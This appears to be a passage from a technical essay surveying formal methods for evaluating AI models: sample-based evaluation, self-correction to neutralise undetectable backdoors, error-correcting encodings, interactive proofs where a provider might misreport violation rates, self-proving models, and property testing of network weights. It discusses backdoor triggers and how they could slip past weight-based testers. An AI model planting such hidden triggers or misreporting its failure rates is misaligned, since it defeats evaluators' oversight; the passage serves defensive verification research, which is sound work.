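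The answer depends on whether a small number of inputs account for most of the use. A distribution is amenable if there are numbers a₁, a₂, …, coming arbitrarily close to zero, such that for every t some set of at most t inputs has total probability at least 1 − aₜ. Talwar's example is a collection of Reddit posts with 4.2 billion word occurrences. The most common 1,000 words make up nearly three quarters of these occurrences, 10,000 words nearly 93%, and 100,000 words nearly 99%. This suggests that a moderate number of words is enough to evaluate a text-to-speech model for English. But if each input consists of 300 random yes/no features, a trillion inputs have a total probability of only 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹.

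An example with two models shows why amenability is necessary. Both answer all n test questions correctly, but on every other input one is right and the other is wrong. The evaluator sees the same answers from both and must give the same estimate. If a new input has a 25% chance of not being among the test questions, the two accuracies differ by 25 percentage points, so the estimate is off by at least 12.5 points for one of the models. The error can approach zero only if the test questions eventually cover nearly all of actual use.

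For amenable distributions, Talwar gives an evaluation method that works however the model was trained. If the model has memorized the answers to common questions, it will also answer them correctly in use. But the method needs a large sample. If use is confined to 1,000 yes/no questions, Talwar's formula requires about 15 million draws to keep the error to at most 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, compared with about 2,050 if the model hasn't seen the test. Most of the 15 million draws are repeats that only help to estimate how common each question is. These estimates must be this precise because a developer who knows the sample could make the model fail on exactly the questions that look rarer in the sample than they are.

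If the distribution isn't amenable, querying the model on new inputs helps even when nobody knows the right answers to them, but only if the correct function belongs to a known class, such as the parities. It isn't enough to check that the model is close to some parity and that it gets the test questions right. A model that memorizes the answers to 1,000 test questions and computes the wrong parity everywhere else can pass both checks and still be wrong on half of all inputs.

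Self-correction reveals this model's errors. The evaluator computes a self-corrected answer to each test question from the model's answers at random other inputs, so the memorized answers have no effect. The self-corrected answers follow the wrong parity, so they disagree with the known answers on about half of the test questions. The evaluator then measures how often the model disagrees with its self-corrected version on fresh inputs. For parities of d features, Talwar's method needs on the order of d/α² old questions with known answers and as many fresh inputs without answers, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the permitted error.

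There must be enough old questions to determine the correct function, so the evaluator could in principle learn that function and not need the model. Talwar responds that learning can be much harder than evaluating. For example, if a small share of the known answers are wrong, learning a parity is believed to be computationally infeasible, but the evaluation remains efficient.

### Removing hidden faults without detecting them

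Goldwasser and colleagues use the same idea against backdoors. Even if a backdoor is undetectable, a user may be able to remove its effect. They assume two things:

- The supplied model is accurate on average. The user can verify this with a modest number of random examples.
- The correct answers are close to a function of a known simple kind, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, and inputs have a known distribution. The user generally has to take this on trust.

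Self-correction guarantees that the corrected answers are essentially the same as those of a clean model defined without reference to the supplied one. For linear functions of n real-valued features, if the supplied model is within δ/(20n) of the correct answer on nearly all inputs, the corrected answer is within δ of the clean model's at every input, except with negligible probability. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the procedure needs no training data. An attacker can still shift the answer by up to δ in either direction.

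This holds even if the attacker chooses the trigger. In the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, no defence could have worked in that case, but their attacker also chose the normal function. Here the attacker has no control over the correct answers.

The supplied model must be very accurate. With 300 features, it must be within 0.00002 of the truth on nearly all inputs to keep the final error to at most 0.1. For polynomials of degree d, the error can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ. It is also hard to think of a task where people use large language models and the correct answers are known to be nearly linear.

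### Encodings that make one error common

Structure can also come from an encoding. An error-correcting code rewrites a message as a longer string, such that the strings for any two messages differ in many places. Let a, b and c be a model's answers to three wordings of one yes/no question, with 1 for "yes". The Hadamard code records the sum, modulo 2, of every subset of the answers:

| Answers | None | a | b | c | a + b | a + c | b + c | a + b + c |
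|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing one answer changes four of the eight entries. For messages of any length, the encodings of two different messages differ in exactly half of their entries.

A code is locally testable if a tester that reads only a few entries of a string can distinguish valid encodings from strings that are far from every valid encoding. The Hadamard code is locally testable because its valid encodings are exactly the linear functions, so the three-point test applies. Self-correction recovers any entry of a slightly damaged encoding.

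Both rows of the table are valid encodings, so this test doesn't reveal that the answers in the second row contradict each other. To find the contradiction, we write the rule as two equations, a + b = 0 and b + c = 0. We include each equation with probability 1/2 and add up the included ones. The left side of the total is the empty sum, a + b, b + c or a + c, each of which is an entry of the encoding. All four entries are 0 in the first row, but b + c and a + c are 1 in the second, so reading one entry reveals the contradiction half the time.

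This probability doesn't fall as the number of rules increases. Suppose a model answers a billion questions in two wordings each and contradicts itself on one question. Checking one question at random finds the contradiction with probability one in a billion. If the two billion answers were encoded, checking twenty random sums of the equations would miss it with probability less than one in a million.

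Probabilistically checkable proofs extend this idea from simple equations to general statements. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) describes them as proofs that a randomized algorithm can check by reading a bounded number of bits. According to the PCP theorem, any proof that can be checked in polynomial time can be rewritten so that reading a constant number of bits gives a fixed chance of detecting a false claim. The Hadamard code is too long for large tables, since N answers have 2ᴺ subsets, but much shorter locally testable codes exist.

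Computing the encoding takes too many queries for an evaluator with black-box access. A typical entry is the sum of about half of all the answers, so computing even one would mean querying about half the table. The model's provider could compute the encoding instead, but might use a repaired table with the contradiction removed. To detect this, the evaluator would have to find the one row where the encoding and the model disagree, which is as hard as the original search. The evaluator can therefore use the encoding to show with few queries that the model is close to a consistent one, but not that it is consistent everywhere.

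### Help from an untrusted provider

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover that may be dishonest tries to convince a weaker verifier of a statement. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and no prover can convince it of a false one except with small probability. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff applied this idea to machine learning in 2021 with PAC verification, in which the verifier checks that a proposed model is nearly as good as any other in its class.

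Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider a provider that makes a claim about its model's average score, such as its accuracy or the share of its answers that are harmless. In the simplest form of their method, the evaluator sends the provider a list of random checks, the provider reports which ones fail, and the evaluator repeats a few of them. The method also applies to a violation rate.

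Suppose the provider claims a violation rate of 5% and the true rate is at least 8%. If the provider runs 18,500 random checks, the share that fail is within one percentage point of the true rate with 95% probability, so it is at least 7%. To report a share within one point of its claim, or at most 6%, the provider has to misreport at least 1% of the checks. If the evaluator repeats 300 of them, chosen at random, it finds a false report with 95% probability without running all 18,500 itself.

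In general, if g is the gap between the error rates that the evaluator must accept and those it must reject, the evaluator's work falls from the order of 1/g² evaluations to the order of 1/g, while the provider does on the order of 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can be improved by more than a constant factor. If the inputs come from real use, the evaluator must still draw on the order of 1/g² of them, unless the error rate is close to 0 or 1. If a program generates the inputs from random numbers, the evaluator needs to generate only about 1/g of them. The provider and the evaluator may also grade some answers differently, as long as the average difference is less than g/2.

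Such a proof lets the evaluator measure common failures with fewer evaluations, but it doesn't make rare ones easier to find. To distinguish a violation rate of zero from one in a million, the evaluator has to set g to about one in a million and needs on the order of a million evaluations, about as many as random checking needs without any help.

Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum's 2022 paper on proofs about distributions covers label-invariant properties, which stay the same when we rename the outcomes. One example is the number of different answers a model gives. Talwar reports that in many cases their proofs greatly reduce the number of samples the verifier needs. According to Couteau and colleagues, the two later extended the proofs to many properties that do depend on the labels. They also showed that for several natural properties, including uniformity, a proof doesn't really help if the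 prover also has far fewer samples than there are outcomes. A language model's provider can compute the probability of any given text, but it can't list 10¹²⁷⁷ possible answers.

### Models that prove their answers

The proofs discussed so far concern averages, but Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to prove each individual answer to a verification algorithm. On a random input, the model gives a correct answer and proves it with high probability. The verifier's protection against false answers is stronger because it holds for every input and every model, however it was trained.

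*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* demonstrates this approach with a transformer that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and proves its answer. For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, because 6 divides both numbers and 6 = 3 · 30 − 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the right side, so it can't be larger than 6. A verifier only needs the two multipliers, 3 and −1, and some arithmetic. According to a summary of the paper, the transformer proved 96% of its answers at best.

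For the remaining 4%, the user knows the proof failed and can discard the answer. Nobody has to search for the inputs on which the model is wrong, and a hidden trigger could at most make the model fail to answer. This is a much better guarantee than any number of consistency checks can provide, but few tasks allow it.

Above all, the verifier needs a formal statement of what is to be proved. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines an interactive proof as a proof that x belongs to a set L, which requires an exact definition of L. Lecture slides from MIT on the work of Amit and colleagues state the claim as f(x) = f*(x), where f* is the true function. For a greatest common divisor, f* has a one-line definition, but nobody can write down f* for legal advice or the value of a policy. The outcome of a forecast is well defined, but no proof of it exists before the event.

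People also have to design the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and explores learned ones. Alternatively, a person can question the model, as in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). But people make mistakes, and the classical guarantees assume that the verifier carries out every check exactly.

A proof of inference certifies that a given model produced a given output, but not that the output is correct. It would stop a provider from secretly substituting a cheaper model.

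Consistency is easier to formalize than truth, because the rule "the answers to every question and its negation sum to one" is a precise statement about a network with known weights. A computer with modest memory could check it by trying all 2³⁰⁰ inputs one after another. Interactive proofs exist for every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, so one exists for this statement too. But the definition of an interactive proof doesn't limit the prover's computing time, and the general method takes the prover exponential time. A practical proof would need a shorter argument for why the network is consistent, and nobody has one for ordinary trained networks.

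### Testing the weights

With white-box access, an evaluator can also apply property testing to the network's weights. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) defines a model in which a query reads one weight instead of one answer. The basic network has n yes/no inputs, one hidden layer of m nodes and a single output, with all weights between −1 and 1. Each hidden node adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative sum with 0. The network returns 1 if the weighted sum of the hidden nodes' values is positive, and 0 otherwise.

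Distance is also defined differently. A network is (ε, δ)-far from computing a function if, even after changes to a share ε of the weights in each layer, it still differs from the function on more than a share δ of all inputs. A network whose answers are almost always right can therefore still be far from correct, if making them right more often would require changing many weights.

Czumaj and Sohler's main positive result is a tester for the function that always returns 0. Deciding exactly whether a network computes this function is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. But the tester needs only on the order of ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶ queries, where λ is the probability of error, regardless of the network's size. The number of queries also doesn't depend on δ as long as δ is at least e^(−n/16), which is about 7 in a billion for a network with 300 inputs.

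The tester reads the weights between a small random sample of input nodes and hidden nodes. It rejects if any input makes this smaller network return 1, with an adjusted output threshold. This works because a network that is far from always returning 0 must have some input on which the final sum is on the order of εnm, and a random sample of nodes preserves such a large sum. For some networks, a tester that tries random inputs would need exponentially many before it saw a 1, while the weight tester rejects these networks with a number of queries that depends only on ε and λ.

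The number of queries no longer appears to depend on how rare the faults are, but only because distance now counts changes to weights. Suppose a single hidden node causes all of a network's faults, as a backdoor could. Removing the node's connections changes only one in m of the weights in each layer, so the tester may accept the network for any ε larger than 1/m.

Czumaj and Sohler also prove that if ε isn't too small, every network of this kind is (ε, δ)-close to either the function that always returns 0 or the function that returns 1 unless all inputs are 0. Both functions are monotone, so a monotonicity tester can accept every network without reading any weights. With 10,000 inputs and δ at 1%, an ε of about 5% is large enough for this to happen. An evaluator would learn nothing from such a test about whether a bail model obeys the order rule.

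Deeper networks need many more queries. For ℓ hidden layers of equal size, the query count grows as 1/ε^(8ℓ), up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1, two hidden layers require about 10¹⁶ queries, more than the number of weights in any current model.

These results measure δ under the uniform distribution. Under an unknown distribution of actual use, no tester with a constant number of queries exists, even for the function that always returns 0. Czumaj and Sohler prove that for every constant k > 1, a distribution-free tester needs at least on the order of n^(1 − 1/k) queries. In the simplest case of the proof, the input nodes form secret pairs, and the two nodes in a pair have identical weights to some hidden nodes. The network returns 1 when exactly one pair is on, and actual use consists only of such inputs. A tester has to read weights from both nodes in a pair to detect anything unusual,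 which takes about √n queries by the birthday paradox. It can draw inputs from actual use, but it reads them one feature at a time, and only two of the n features are on. Larger secret groups raise the bound towards n. For a network with 300 inputs, the bound is still below 300 queries, so it is an obstacle only for testers that must read a small part of a very large network.
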